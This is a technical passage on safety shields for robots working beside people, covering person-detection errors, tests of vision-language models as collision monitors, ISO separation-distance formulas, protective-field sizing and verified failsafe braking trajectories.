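If the detector misses a person, the safety guarantee fails, however careful the rest of the calculation is. A false detection is harmless to people but stops the robot unnecessarily. A camera at 30 images a second takes 108,000 images an hour, so a false detection in just one image out of 10,000 would stop the robot about 11 times an hour.

Systems usually filter out brief errors by waiting for confirmation. Requiring a detection in three images in a row removes most of them but adds a delay of 67 ms, during which a person moving at 2.0 m/s covers 13 cm. Laser scanners involve the same trade-off between fewer errors and a faster response. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ-V series* lists a fastest response of 80 ms when the scanner needs two scans to confirm an object and 640 ms when it needs sixteen. At 1.6 m/s, the highest speed for which Keyence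 specifies detection, a person covers 13 cm in the first case and just over a metre in the second. Pereira and colleagues assume a higher speed, 2.0 m/s.

Confirmation helps less against missed people, because consecutive images look much alike and a detector that misses somebody in one will probably miss them in the next. It is also hard to show by testing that such misses are rare enough. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous misses happen less than once in a million hours, a developer would need about three million hours of testing without one. That would take about 340 years with one robot, or four months with a thousand. Any change to the network would then put the result in doubt.

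### Vision-language models as monitors

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, is attractive as a monitor because it can recognise situations that nobody programmed, such as a child climbing onto the table. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests whether such models can also detect when a robot is touching somebody or about to. Its benchmark, TouchSafeBench, uses scenes of a mobile robot sharing a home with a person, generated in a simulator that records every contact exactly. In the first task, the model receives images of three moments from each clip and classifies the clip as safe, a collision with the surroundings or a collision with the person. In the second, it predicts which collision, if any, is about to happen.

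The score is the macro-F1. For each of the three answers, F1 combines the share of the model's calls that were right with the share of real cases it found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the three answers, so a model can't score well by always answering "safe". Random guessing gives about 33%. On the current state, the best model, GPT-5.5 with four camera views, scored 56.2%, while a human expert with the same views scored 74.1%. On early warning, the best model scored 51.2% using only the cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head. The expert scored 59.9% with those two views and 75.3% with more.

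The individual errors matter more for a shield. Averaged over all models and inputs, the models recognised only 39% of the collisions with a person and 57% of those about to happen. They also raised many false alarms in near misses, where the person was close but no contact followed. Even with all four views, GPT-5.5 warned of a collision in 74% of these clips and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 70%, compared with 22% for the expert. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model trained for robotics, got its false alarms down to 14% with one type of depth image, but mostly because it warned less often, and its macro-F1 there was only 38%.

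Giving the models depth images didn't reliably help. Wang and colleagues argue that a depth image is of little use until the model can relate it to the shape of the robot's body and the position of its cameras. A test on real recordings of people walking around a robot is consistent with this. GPT-5.5 had to tell whether a person was within 1.0 m of the robot, and it was right 52% of the time, close to chance. Its answers nearly always agreed with its own distance estimates, but those estimates correlated only weakly with the measured distances (0.24). *EgoSafetyBench (2026)*, a set of 1,200 scenarios filmed from a robot's viewpoint, also found that these models miss particular hazards and are misled by some visual cues.

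Wang and colleagues tested models that were available in May 2026, and newer ones may well do better. Their human reference is a single person. Better judgement wouldn't remove the delay, though. If a model takes half a second to answer, a hand moving at 2.0 m/s travels a metre in that time.

This suggests using the model in addition to geometric limits, not in place of them. The geometric layer runs many times a second and keeps the robot away from any object in its path. The model runs more slowly and classifies the object as a box, which the robot may pass closely, or a person, for whom it should stop. An old classification can still be dangerous, because a hand may have appeared since the model identified the box. One solution is to keep the robot's safety margin small just after the model identifies a box, then widen it until the next classification arrives. This still relies on the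 model to recognise people, since misclassifying a person as a box shrinks the margin around that person.

### Outside the laboratory

Most published guarantees rest on motion capture because a proof needs a maximum error and a maximum delay, and motion capture comes close to supplying both. Pereira and colleagues write that any sensor, such as a camera, could track the worker. This is true mathematically, since only the values of $\delta$ and $T$ would change. Suppose a depth camera could be wrong by 5 cm. With the 94 ms delay, the capsules would grow by 0.59 m, compared with 0.38 m for motion capture with a 4 mm error. The robot would lose another 21 cm of working space around the person. That loss would be tolerable if the error were proven never to exceed 5 cm, but nobody has proven this for a learned pose estimator.

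Laboratory conditions also remove the problem of missed people. In Pereira and colleagues' study, an experimenter attached markers to each participant, so the people to track were identified in advance. The system would not detect a colleague who walked in without markers. Their method calls for a stop if a sensor fails or the system can't confirm that it has detected everyone nearby. This check is fairly simple with markers, but a camera-based system would have to recognise that it had missed somebody, which is the same detection problem.

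A factory can combine the two kinds of sensor. If a rated scanner sets the limits and an unrated camera is only allowed to slow the robot further, camera errors can't weaken the protection, but the camera can't make the robot more productive either. To let the robot keep working while somebody stands at the table, the shield has to rely on the camera to confirm that the person's hands are out of the way.

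The chip maker NVIDIA is trying to make the detection of people trustworthy enough for safety functions on warehouse robots and forklifts. In its example, a forklift is loading a trailer, and its own safety sensors keep mistaking the walls and cargo for obstacles. The system uses cameras around the loading area to look for people, and if it finds none, it switches off the forklift's own protection until somebody enters. Missing a person is especially dangerous here because the forklift's own protection is then off too. To reduce this risk, a separate program restores that protection if a camera is blocked or the images are unlike the training data, for instance because a light has failed. The system also discards detections that arrive too late. The detector can still miss a person in an ordinary image, which these checks may not catch. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the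 safety concept for this example, a step that comes before certifying a finished system. A technical specification on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in preparation when NVIDIA announced the system.

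## Setting the stopping distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which the robot can still come to rest before a person reaches it. The capsule calculations included most of this distance implicitly, by enlarging the body capsules. Standards bodies and factory engineers usually write it as one sum, which makes it easier to see which assumption adds the most distance.

### The terms of the sum

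Suppose a person starts towards the robot just after the sensor has measured their position. For a reaction time $T_r$ the robot carries on as before, while the sensor takes its next measurement, the computer processes it and the stop command travels to the brakes. The robot then brakes for a time $T_s$. ISO/TS 15066 adds up the distances that the person and the robot can cover in this time, along with allowances for error:

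$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The person can keep moving the whole time, so at a speed $v_h$ towards the robot they cover $S_h = v_h (T_r + T_s)$. The robot covers $S_r = v_r T_r$ at its original speed $v_r$ before the brakes engage. If it then slows at a constant rate, its average speed while braking is half of $v_r$, and the braking distance is $S_s = \tfrac{1}{2} v_r T_s$. Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, collect the three terms in one line:

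$$S_p = (v_r + v_h)\,T_r + \left(\tfrac{v_r}{2} + v_h\right) T_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

During braking, the robot covers half the distance it would at its initial speed, while the person is assumed to keep approaching without slowing. The assumed human speed therefore matters a great deal, especially for a slow arm.

The intrusion distance $C$ is how far a body part can get past a sensor before the sensor reacts. Fingers can slip between the beams of a light curtain. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, quote the rule from ISO 13855, $C = 8(d - 14)$, where $d$ is the size in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. $C$ is 128 mm for the curtain described earlier, which detects objects at least 30 mm wide, and zero for one that detects objects down to 14 mm. Bricher and Müller used a depth camera, in which one pixel covers at most 8.5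 mm at a distance of 4 m, so they left $C$ out and counted the camera's depth error under $Z_d$.

Bricher and Müller compared four kinds of neural network with motion capture. Even the methods that located individual body parts could be off by about 15 cm in depth at distances below 4 m, and at 6 m the error for some body parts exceeded half a metre. They calculated their "upper error bounds" by adding the standard deviation to the average error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one reading in six exceeds such a bound, so a shield using these values for $Z_d$ would have no guarantee.

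The last term, $Z_r$, covers errors in the robot's own position. Podgorelec and colleagues put it at about 0.1 mm and neglect it. Bricher and Müller's robot has the same repeatability, meaning how closely it returns to a previous position. But the arm position from their own geometric model differed from the manufacturer's by 7 to 11 mm along each axis. A shield computes distances from such a model, so the larger figure is the relevant one, though it is still small next to the other terms.

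### The shorter formula

A simpler formula is enough when the danger stays inside a fixed area:

$$S = K \cdot T + C$$

Here $K$ is the person's approach speed and $T$ the total time from detection to standstill. Pereira and colleagues used it for the ordinary stop zone against which they tested their own method. They drew an imaginary box around the whole space in which the robot worked. The robot never left the box, so its own movement needed no term. With the 2.0 m/s and 186 ms from the capsule calculation, they got

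$$S = 2.0 \times 0.186 = 0.372 \text{ m}$$

with $C$ at zero because motion capture has no beams to reach through. The body capsules grew by the same amount, but the two methods differ in where the 0.372 m starts. With the box, the robot has to stop when a hand comes within 0.372 m of any place it might work, even if the arm is at the other end.

Most of the 186 ms is braking time, the longest the robot needed to stop during a set of repeated motions. A learned policy has no such set, so its designers have to find the longest stop over every pose, speed and load that the policy could produce, or enforce limits on speed and load outside the policy. Otherwise $T$ accounts only for what the policy has done so far.

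Measuring $T$ also takes some care. Bricher and Müller had the robot controller flash a lamp in view of the camera, and measured the time from the flash until the robot had slowed down. The delay was longest when the lamp flashed just after the camera had taken an image, since most of the processing then had to run twice. They recorded the longest delay in five minutes for each method. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, says in its guide *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* that an engineer who measures $T$ on a machine uses the highest of ten readings. Even under unchanged conditions, the next stop has a 1 in 11 chance of taking longer than all ten, so it makes sense to add a tolerance.

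The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 renamed the intrusion distance and added a term for uncertainty. Pilz gives the new formula as

$$S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z$$

where $D_{DS}$ is the "reaching distance", formerly $C$, and $Z$ covers matters such as measurement error and brakes that weaken with use. The result must be at least 100 mm. For hazards that move, the formula includes a further term:

$$S_M = v_0 T - \tfrac{d}{2}\, t_m^2 + \tfrac{a}{2}\, t_c^2$$

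In this term $v_0$ is the machine's speed at the start, $d$ its deceleration, $t_m$ the braking time, $a$ its possible acceleration and $t_c$ the response time of the safety controls. If the machine isn't accelerating, $S_M$ equals $S_r + S_s$. The last part allows for a machine that is still speeding up when the person appears, as a robot arm often is at the start of a motion. A machine that gains speed while the controls respond also travels an extra $a\, t_c\, t_m$ while braking. Pilz's printed formula omits this distance, so a designer should check this case against the standard itself.

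### Where 1.6 and 2.0 m/s come from

ISO 13855 gives two approach speeds, and the designer starts with 2.0 m/s, the speed of a reaching hand. If the resulting distance is more than 0.5 m, the designer may use the walking speed of 1.6 m/s instead, but the distance must still be at least 0.5 m. With a $T$ of 0.3 s, for example, 2.0 m/s gives 0.60 m and 1.6 m/s gives 0.48 m, which the designer rounds up to 0.5 m. With Pereira and colleagues' 186 ms, the distance at 2.0 m/s is below 0.5 m, so the designer keeps that speed. The rule makes sense because a person close to the machine only has to reach out, while someone further away has to walk first.

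ISO describes these speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", but neither is a measured maximum, and ISO notes that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower. The standard covers only the protection of people aged 14 and over.

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, also uses 1.6 m/s, but for the speed of a hand. Its *Machine Guarding eTool* gives the figure as 63 inches per second. The figure determines how far the start buttons of a metal-stamping press must be from the point where the press closes, so that a worker who presses them can't reach back in to straighten a part. *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications* (Garnett, Davis and colleagues, 2018) traces it to an experiment Löbl published in 1935. Five men pushed the levers of a mock press, let go and touched a target, 79 times in all. The fastest reached 1.58 m/s, which Löbl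 rounded up.

Garnett and colleagues repeated the experiment with 60 people aged 19 to 30, half of them women, and used motion capture. The participants reached for a target 107 cm above the floor. When they started from buttons at waist height, the 95th percentile of hand speed was 1.51 m/s, so the old constant of 1.6 m/s covered nearly everyone. The hand moves faster on the way down, so when they started from buttons at shoulder height, the 95th percentile was 2.83 m/s and the old constant covered fewer than one participant in ten.

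These speeds are averages over the whole reach, not momentary peaks. The upper buttons were 53 cm above the target, so even at 2.83 m/s the movement lasted at least 0.19 s, about as long as Pereira and colleagues' robot takes to react and stop. A hand at that speed covers 0.53 m in 186 ms, more than the calculated distance of 0.37 m. The participants had practised and were told to move quickly, so few reaches at a workbench will be this fast. But a person lunging to catch a falling part also moves quickly, and Pereira and Althoff's recordings included everyday movements too fast for a 1.6 m/s model.

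### Assuming a slower person

Some researchers assume a lower human speed than the standard does. Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, had people and robot arms place small blocks on the same table. Their controller has no hard stop. It computes the forces of imaginary springs and dampers that pull the robot towards its goal and push it away from hands. To compare its behaviour with ISO/TS 15066, they calculated a protective separation distance, using a human speed of 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. The robot moved at 0.3 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.08 s and a stopping time of 0.15 s. The right-hand column repeats their calculation with the 1.6 m/s from ISO 13855.

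| Term | Person at 0.8 m/s | Person at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 0.184 m | 0.368 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.024 m | 0.024 m |
| Braking distance | 0.023 m | 0.023 m |
| Intrusion distance | 0.080 m | 0.080 m |
| Sensor error | 0.020 m | 0.020 m |
| Robot position error | 0.020 m | 0.020 m |
| Total | 0.351 m | 0.535 m |

The lower speed halves the human term and shortens the total by 18 cm. Nothing else in the table could save as much, and removing all of the robot's own movement would save less than 5 cm.

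The distance that Zhang and colleagues call conservative seems too short. A person reaching across a small table can easily exceed 0.8 m/s. The 80 ms reaction time also looks too low, because the hand tracker ran at 10 Hz, so a hand can move for 100 ms before the next image. Adding these 100 ms to the reaction time and using a speed of 1.6 m/s gives a distance of 0.72 m, about twice the published figure.

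The robot didn't always stay 0.35 m from the hand either. In runs of more than a minute, with five participants for each spring setting, the average time it spent closer than that ranged from 0.5 to 4.6 seconds. The smallest gap averaged between 0.2 and 0.3 m. Zhang and colleagues showed that stiffer and longer-range springs reduce the time spent too close, but a shield would have to reduce it to zero.

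### Distances picked by hand

Research code often uses a round number instead of a calculated distance. For example, the imaginary damper in Zhang and colleagues' controller starts to act when a hand is 0.5 m from the gripper, and they give no derivation. The language-model prompt mentioned earlier slows a humanoid to 30% of its speed when someone is within 1.0 m. Such a number may be safe for a slow, light arm, but nobody can tell when it stops being safe. Unlike a derived distance, it doesn't change when an engineer doubles the robot's speed or installs a slower camera.

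A partly derived distance can be more misleading, because it looks careful. The safety agent by Huang and colleagues lets the robot run at full speed if

$$d \ge v_{\max} T + 1.5\, d_{\text{brake}}$$

where $d$ is the gap, $v_{\max}$ the highest speed at which person and robot approach each other, and $d_{\text{brake}}$ the robot's longest braking distance. The factor of 1.5 appears to leave a generous margin. But $T$ includes only the time for sensing and computing, and the person can go on walking while the robot brakes. Take a robot that moves at 1.0 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 0.2 s and 0.10 m to stop, so the formula allows 0.15 m for the braking phase. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.32 m in that phase, so 0.42 m is necessary. With constant braking, the extra half of $d_{\text{brake}}$ only makes up for the person's movement if the robot is at least four times as fast as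 the person. Huang and colleagues used a language model to help extract the rule from a safety standard, and intended engineers to verify the result. This is the kind of error that they would have to catch.

### Flicker and the limit for resuming

With a single distance limit, the robot can stop and start repeatedly when a person stays near that limit. Suppose it stops whenever the gap is below 1.00 m and moves whenever the gap is larger, and somebody is working at a bench almost exactly 1.00 m away. Slight swaying and a few millimetres of sensor noise then move the reading back and forth across the limit. The repeated stopping strains the motors and is unpleasant for the person, and the task barely advances.

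The usual remedy is to set two limits. The robot stops below 1.00 m but resumes only above, say, 1.10 m. To keep noise alone from restarting the robot, the gap between the limits must be more than twice the largest sensor error. A gap of 1 cm is enough for a motion-capture system accurate to 4 mm. With a camera that can be wrong by 5 cm, the gap must be more than 10 cm, and wider still to allow for a person swaying. Safety depends on the stop limit, so the designer can choose any resume limit above it. A higher resume limit means fewer restarts but longer waits. If the worker at the bench leans back to 1.05 m, the robot stands still although it could safely run. *RHINO*'s supervisor, described at the beginning, uses the same limit for stopping and resuming.

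Flicker has another cause when the required distance depends on the robot's speed. A robot that has slowed down needs less room, so the safety check passes again and the robot speeds up until the check fails. Pereira and colleagues observed this at middle distances, where the check alternated between safe and unsafe. The effect is useful in their system because the robot ends up moving at a reduced speed that nobody had to program. To keep the motion smooth, they limited the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A lower jerk limit makes the motion smoother, but the robot takes longer to stop and so has to keep a larger distance.

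### Slowing down in stages

A robot that slows before it has to stop can keep working with a person fairly close. Huang and colleagues use three zones. The robot runs at full speed in the outermost zone, runs at reduced speed in the middle one, and stops in the innermost.

With fixed steps, the speed still jumps at each boundary. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, a study from the Fraunhofer institute for manufacturing engineering in Stuttgart, describe production cells with a continuous transition. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field, with boundary $d_0$, and an outer warning field, with boundary $d_1$. Between the two, the robot runs at a fraction of its normal speed:

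$$s(d) = \frac{d - d_0}{d_1 - d_0}$$

The fraction rises linearly from 0 at the inner boundary to 1 at the outer one. A more complex curve would allow slightly higher speeds at some distances, but Bajrami and colleagues found the straight line sufficient, and a safety assessor can understand it easily.

A robot that slows in stages still needs a stop limit. If the slowing depends on an uncertified program, the protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop from full speed.

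### How large the field should be

Bajrami and colleagues treat the size of the protective field as a choice with a best answer. The radius $R$ must satisfy

$$R \ge v t_r + v_h \left( t_r + \frac{v}{a_{\max}} \right) + \frac{v^2}{2 a_{\max}} + C$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed, $t_r$ the reaction time and $a_{\max}$ the hardest permitted braking. This is the same sum as before, with $v / a_{\max}$ as the stopping time and the sensor error included in $C$. For the human speed $v_h$ they take 1.6 m/s from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855. As an illustration, suppose the reaction time is 0.2 s and the robot brakes at 5 m/s²:

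| Robot speed | Robot's movement | Person's movement | Radius, without $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0 m | 0.32 m | 0.32 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.125 m | 0.48 m | 0.605 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.64 m | 0.94 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.525 m | 0.80 m | 1.325 m |

Even a robot that hardly moves needs 0.32 m, because the person keeps walking during the reaction time. A limit of 0.5 m would permit a robot speed of about 0.33 m/s here, and less once $C$ is added. Halving the speed from 1.0 to 0.5 m/s makes the field 33.5 cm smaller. Halving the reaction time instead saves 26 cm without slowing the robot. Braking twice as hard saves 21 cm, but robots with heavy loads often can't do this because it could damage the motors, the workpiece or whatever holds it.

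A larger field thus permits a faster robot. It also extends further into the surrounding floor, where people walk past who have no business with the robot, and each of them causes a protective stop. A small field is rarely entered, but the robot in it has to be slow. To find the best compromise, Bajrami and colleagues compare a few permitted fields and pick the one with the lowest cost:

$$\text{cost}_j = c_s \lambda_j + c_p \cdot \frac{v_{\text{nom}} - v_j}{v_{\text{nom}}}$$

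For field $j$, $\lambda_j$ is the expected rate of protective stops and $v_j$ is the highest speed the field permits. The normal speed is $v_{\text{nom}}$. The weights $c_s$ and $c_p$ convert stops and slow running, respectively, into lost time. The objective doesn't include risk of injury because every candidate field must first satisfy the inequality.

As an invented example, suppose each stop loses 12 seconds, including the restart, and running at half speed loses 300 seconds an hour. At its normal 1.0 m/s, the robot uses the large field, which people enter 40 times an hour. At 0.5 m/s, it uses the small field, which people enter 10 times an hour. The robot then loses 480 seconds an hour with the large field and 120 + 300 = 420 with the small one, so the small field is better. In a quieter part of the factory with half as many people, the losses are 240 and 360 seconds, and the large field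 is better.

The formula simplifies the cost of running slowly. A motion takes twice as long at half speed and four times as long at quarter speed, so the extra time triples between the two, but the cost in the formula rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 of $c_p$. The method may therefore favour small fields and slow robots too much, unless the candidates are all fairly close to the normal speed.

### Two production cells

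The rate of stops depends on how people move around the cell, which nobody knows when the cell is new. Bajrami and colleagues therefore mounted a depth camera in cells already in use at two companies and recorded people's positions over several shifts. Software located each person's joints, projected the person onto the floor plan and classified them as working at the cell or passing by. The researchers replayed the recorded paths against each candidate field and counted the stops it would have caused. This tests every candidate on the same traffic, but it assumes that people would walk the same paths around a different field.

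The camera only gathers data for a recommendation, which a safety engineer reviews before anyone changes the field. If the camera misses someone, the recommendation gets worse, but the laser scanner still stops the robot. The companies would not have allowed the camera into a working cell otherwise.

In both cells, people spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture and rarely entered much of the rest of the field. For one cell, Bajrami and colleagues report that the safety distance could shrink from 1.744 m to 1.435 m and still meet the requirement. Across both cells, output rose by 9% on average over the test period. They don't report how much of this gain came from fewer stops and how much from changes in speed, and confidentiality agreements keep the underlying data private. They also caution that two cells are too few to be representative. They cite a study that found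 a larger gain, with task time falling by up to 26.5% when the zones changed continuously with the robot's motion, but that study assumed ideal sensing.

Despite a 9% gain and much persuasion, the researchers found no test customers beyond the two, and some firms worried about data protection. Even the two participants hesitated to alter a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German system integrators in which 66% expected safety data to help with risk assessment, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation.

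This reluctance would be a bigger obstacle for a robot whose learned policy changes every few weeks. If the approved distance depends on how fast each version moves, the safety case has to be reviewed again after every update. A speed cap and a stopping time that hold for any policy would avoid this, but the distance would be larger than most versions need.

Bajrami and colleagues suggest choosing the field before a cell goes into operation, to avoid reopening an approved concept. But the movement data only exist once people are working around the cell. Their results suggest that data from a similar cell would be a poor substitute, because traffic differed noticeably even between cells of comparable size and equipment.

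## Checking a braking motion before every step

A fixed distance has to allow for the longest stop the robot might need, even when the arm is moving slowly or away from the person. A shield can instead calculate, every few milliseconds, how the robot would brake from its current motion and whether anybody could get in the way before it stopped. The robot takes its next step only if it could still brake safely afterwards. Researchers call this reserve braking motion a failsafe trajectory.

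### The loop

Pereira and colleagues set out the procedure in full. While the robot carries out one step, the program prepares the next:

1. Take the next piece of the intended motion, lasting one control cycle.
2. Append a braking motion that starts where this piece ends and brings the robot to rest.
3. Compute the robot's reachable occupancy, which is all the space its links could occupy from the start of the piece until rest.
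4. Compute the reachable occupancy of every person up to the same moment, starting from the last measured positions.
5. Test whether the robot's volumes overlap with anybody's, using capsules.
6. If nothing overlaps, adopt the new plan. Otherwise keep the old plan, which continues with the braking motion from the previous cycle.

Suppose a cycle lasts 4 ms and the robot is executing the step from 0 to 4 ms. It already has a verified braking motion that would start at 4 ms. The program now plans the step from 4 to 8 ms, with a new braking motion that would start at 8 ms. If this plan passes the test, the robot takes the step and the new braking motion replaces the old one. If it fails, the robot starts to brake at 4 ms. The program therefore never has to compute a braking motion after detecting a danger, because it verified one before the robot took the step.

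The same rule applies when the computer is too slow to complete a new plan in time. The robot follows the old plan and brakes, so it gets less work done but doesn't endanger anyone.

In *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory* (2017), Beckert, Pereira and Althoff use the idea of short verified plans, which Petti and Fraichard proposed in 2005 as a way to avoid states from which a collision is inevitable. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield, described at the beginning, computes all such states in advance, which is impractical for a six-joint arm next to a moving person because there are far too many combinations. The loop only has to find one safe motion from the state the robot is about to enter. It may reject some states from which the robot could avoid a collision another way, such as by dodging sideways, but it doesn't accept any from which a collision is inevitable.

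### Why the loop works

The property to prove is that at every moment $t$

$$\mathcal{O}_{\text{robot}}(t) \cap \mathcal{O}_{\text{person}}(t) = \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad \dot q(t) = 0$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the space that the robot or the person could occupy and $\dot q$ is the speed of the robot's joints. In words, the robot is either out of reach or standing still. The proof is by induction over the control cycles, and shows that the robot starts every cycle with a verified plan that ends at rest.

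In the first cycle the robot is at rest, and its plan is to stay there. This satisfies the condition wherever people are.

Now suppose the robot starts some later cycle with a verified plan. If the new plan passes the test, the robot uses it for the next cycle. If the new plan fails, the robot still has the rest of the old plan, which also ends at rest. Either way, it starts the next cycle with a verified plan, so by induction it always has one.

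The program verified the old plan with an older measurement, and the person has moved since. But the volume around the person already included everywhere they could reach before the robot came to rest, so it allowed for a hand coming 2 cm closer, for example. A new measurement can show that it is unsafe to continue, but the old braking motion is still safe unless the person has exceeded the assumed speed limit.

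Nothing in the proof depends on how the policy chooses its motions, so it holds even for an untrained network that outputs random goals.

### What has to be true

The guarantee rests on assumptions about the person, the sensors and the robot:

- No part of the body moves faster than the assumed limit.
- The sensors' error and delay stay below known maximum values.
- The robot follows its planned motion, including the braking, with at most a known error.
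- The system detects every person whom the robot could reach.

Even closely related shields assume different maximum speeds for people. The first version for reinforcement learning assumed 2.0 m/s, while *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* assumes 1.6 m/s. Beckert and colleagues tested the effects of setting this limit too low or too high. With a limit of 1.6 m/s, the robot worked well near people, but when somebody moved faster, it wasn't always clear that the arm had stopped before they could reach it. With limits high enough for the fastest movements on record, a person had to stay 2 to 3 m away to avoid delaying the robot.

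One solution is to run two checks in each cycle. The first requires the robot to stop before a person moving at up to 1.6 m/s can reach it. The second assumes people can move faster than that, but only requires every point on the robot to be slower than a chosen speed, such as 0.25 m/s, by the time anyone could touch it. A person who lunges at the robot might therefore be hit, but the arm would be moving slowly.

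The assumption about tracking is easy to overlook, but if the gripper holds something heavier than the controller expects, the arm may brake later than planned and leave the volume that the program checked. The 2022 shield relied on the robot following its path exactly. *A General Safety Framework* allows for a known maximum tracking error and enlarges the robot's volumes to match, but somebody still has to establish that maximum for every load the robot might pick up.

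*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* replaces the maximum sensing error with a probability. It runs the same loop on camera images, and a neural network predicts where each joint of the body will be over the next fraction of a second. Around each prediction it draws a ball. Recordings that the network had not trained on determine the size, chosen so that the ball should contain the joint 99.99% of the time. For a dangerous failure, a joint has to leave its ball and the robot has to hit the person during a motion that the check approved. The expected number of such failures per hour is therefore at most

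$$900{,}000 \times 0.013 \times 8.1 \times 10^{-11} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-7}$$

The first factor is the number of checks in an hour, at one every 4 ms. The second is an upper bound on the share of predictions in which at least one joint leaves its ball. To estimate the third, the researchers replayed 436 failed predictions in simulation at 265 billion random positions around a robot. Four of these led to contact.

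The result is just below the $10^{-6}$ that performance level d allows, with 99.999% confidence. The calculation also avoids the millions of hours of testing that a direct measurement would take. But the third factor depends on where the simulation puts the person. In this simulation, the person was always within 10 m of the robot but in its path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. Someone who shares a table with the robot might be in its path for 30 minutes an hour. If failures rose in proportion, the failure rate would be about twelve times the limit.

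The test movements also came from a single actor, and the researchers removed those faster than 2.0 m/s. They assume that exactly one person is present throughout, so the figure doesn't cover a colleague who walks in. The paper calls the bound necessary but not sufficient for level d, which also requires safeguards against hardware and software faults. The system has a single processing channel with no backup.

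Even if all the assumptions hold, a person can still walk into a robot that has stopped. The condition in the proof permits this contact because the joint speed is zero. The contact matters little with a smooth, padded arm, but a stationary gripper holding a knife can still cut somebody. The guarantee also doesn't cover finishing the task, since the loop keeps the robot still for as long as someone stands in the way.

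### Braking along the path

Step 2 of the loop doesn't specify how the robot should brake. Most of these shields use path-consistent braking, in which the robot slows down along the path it was already following. The planned motion is a function $\xi(s)$ that gives the joint positions at each planned time $s$. Normally $s$ advances by one second per second. To slow the robot, the shield lowers this rate, $\dot s$. At $\dot s = 0.5$ the arm passes through the same positions at half speed, and at $\dot s = 0$ it stands still. Pereira and colleagues don't allow negative values, so the arm never backs up.

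This reduces planning a stop to choosing one number over time, instead of six or seven joint movements. A path that avoids the table at full speed also avoids it during braking. Pereira and colleagues add that people may find the robot easier to predict because it stays on its planned path. Staying on the path also matters for learned policies, which can behave badly when a shield pushes the arm into an unfamiliar position.

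The motors limit how quickly $\dot s$ can change. By the chain rule, the acceleration of a joint is

$$\ddot q = \xi''(s)\, \dot s^2 + \xi'(s)\, \ddot s$$

The first term is the acceleration that the planned motion needs anyway, and the second is what the braking adds. Let $a_{\max}$ be the joint's acceleration limit and $\theta$ the largest value of $|\xi''|$ on the stretch of path from $s_a$ to $s_b$. The joint stays within its limit if

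$$|\ddot s| \le \frac{a_{\max} - \theta}{|\xi'(s_a)| + \theta\,(s_b - s_a)}$$

The numerator is the acceleration left for braking. The denominator is the highest planned speed the joint could reach on this stretch, which is its starting speed plus the most it could gain. The program calculates the bound for every joint and uses the smallest. A similar formula limits the jerk.

For example, suppose a joint moves at 1 rad/s, with an acceleration limit of 10 rad/s² and a planned acceleration of up to 2 rad/s². For a stretch of 0.15 s, the bound is $8 / 1.3 \approx 6.2$ per second squared, so reducing $\dot s$ from 1 to 0 takes about 0.16 s. In that time the robot covers 0.08 s of its planned path, which is less than the assumed 0.15 s, so the calculation is valid. If the robot had needed more than 0.15 s, the program would have repeated the calculation with a longer stretch. The jerk limit makes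 the real stop slightly longer.

If the planned motion needs up to 9 rad/s², only 1 rad/s² is left for braking, and the formula no longer gives a valid stop. The robot always needs a longer stretch to stop than the program assumed, and assuming a longer one weakens the permitted braking further. This method therefore can't plan a stop when a policy drives the motors close to their limits. One remedy is to reserve some acceleration for braking. The 2022 shield planned ordinary motions with at most 2 rad/s² but allowed 10 rad/s² for a stop. Ignoring jerk, a joint moving at its top speed of 2 rad/s needs 0.2 s to stop with the higher limit and 1 s with the lower one.

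The robot recovers its speed by the same method. In every cycle of a stop, the program plans one step in which $\dot s$ rises again, appends a new braking motion and tests the result. As soon as a plan passes, the robot speeds up, even if it hasn't come to rest. Pereira and colleagues also describe recovery to a fraction of the planned speed, for motions so close to the motor limits that the program can't plan a return to full speed. At middle distances, where the test alternates between pass and fail, the arm doesn't shudder because, as Beckert and colleagues point out, each switch changes only the jerk, so the acceleration has no sudden jumps.

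The main drawback is that the robot can't get out of the way. If a person leans across its path, the arm stops until the person moves or the policy outputs another path.

### Fast checks and slow decisions

A policy can choose another path without taking part in the safety check. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) separated the two tasks. The policy chose a new goal for the joints every 200 ms. The shield planned a motion towards this goal and checked it every 4 ms. Each check took 0.5 ms on average on a laptop.

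This difference in rates lets the robot work closer to people. If the shield ran only when the policy acted, it would have to check 200 ms of motion at once, plus the braking. A person moving at 2.0 m/s covers 0.40 m in 200 ms, so every capsule around the body would be that much larger. With a check every 4 ms, the extra is only 8 mm. Running 1,000 checks a second would shrink the capsules by another 6 mm, which hardly matters compared with the distance a person can cover while the robot brakes.

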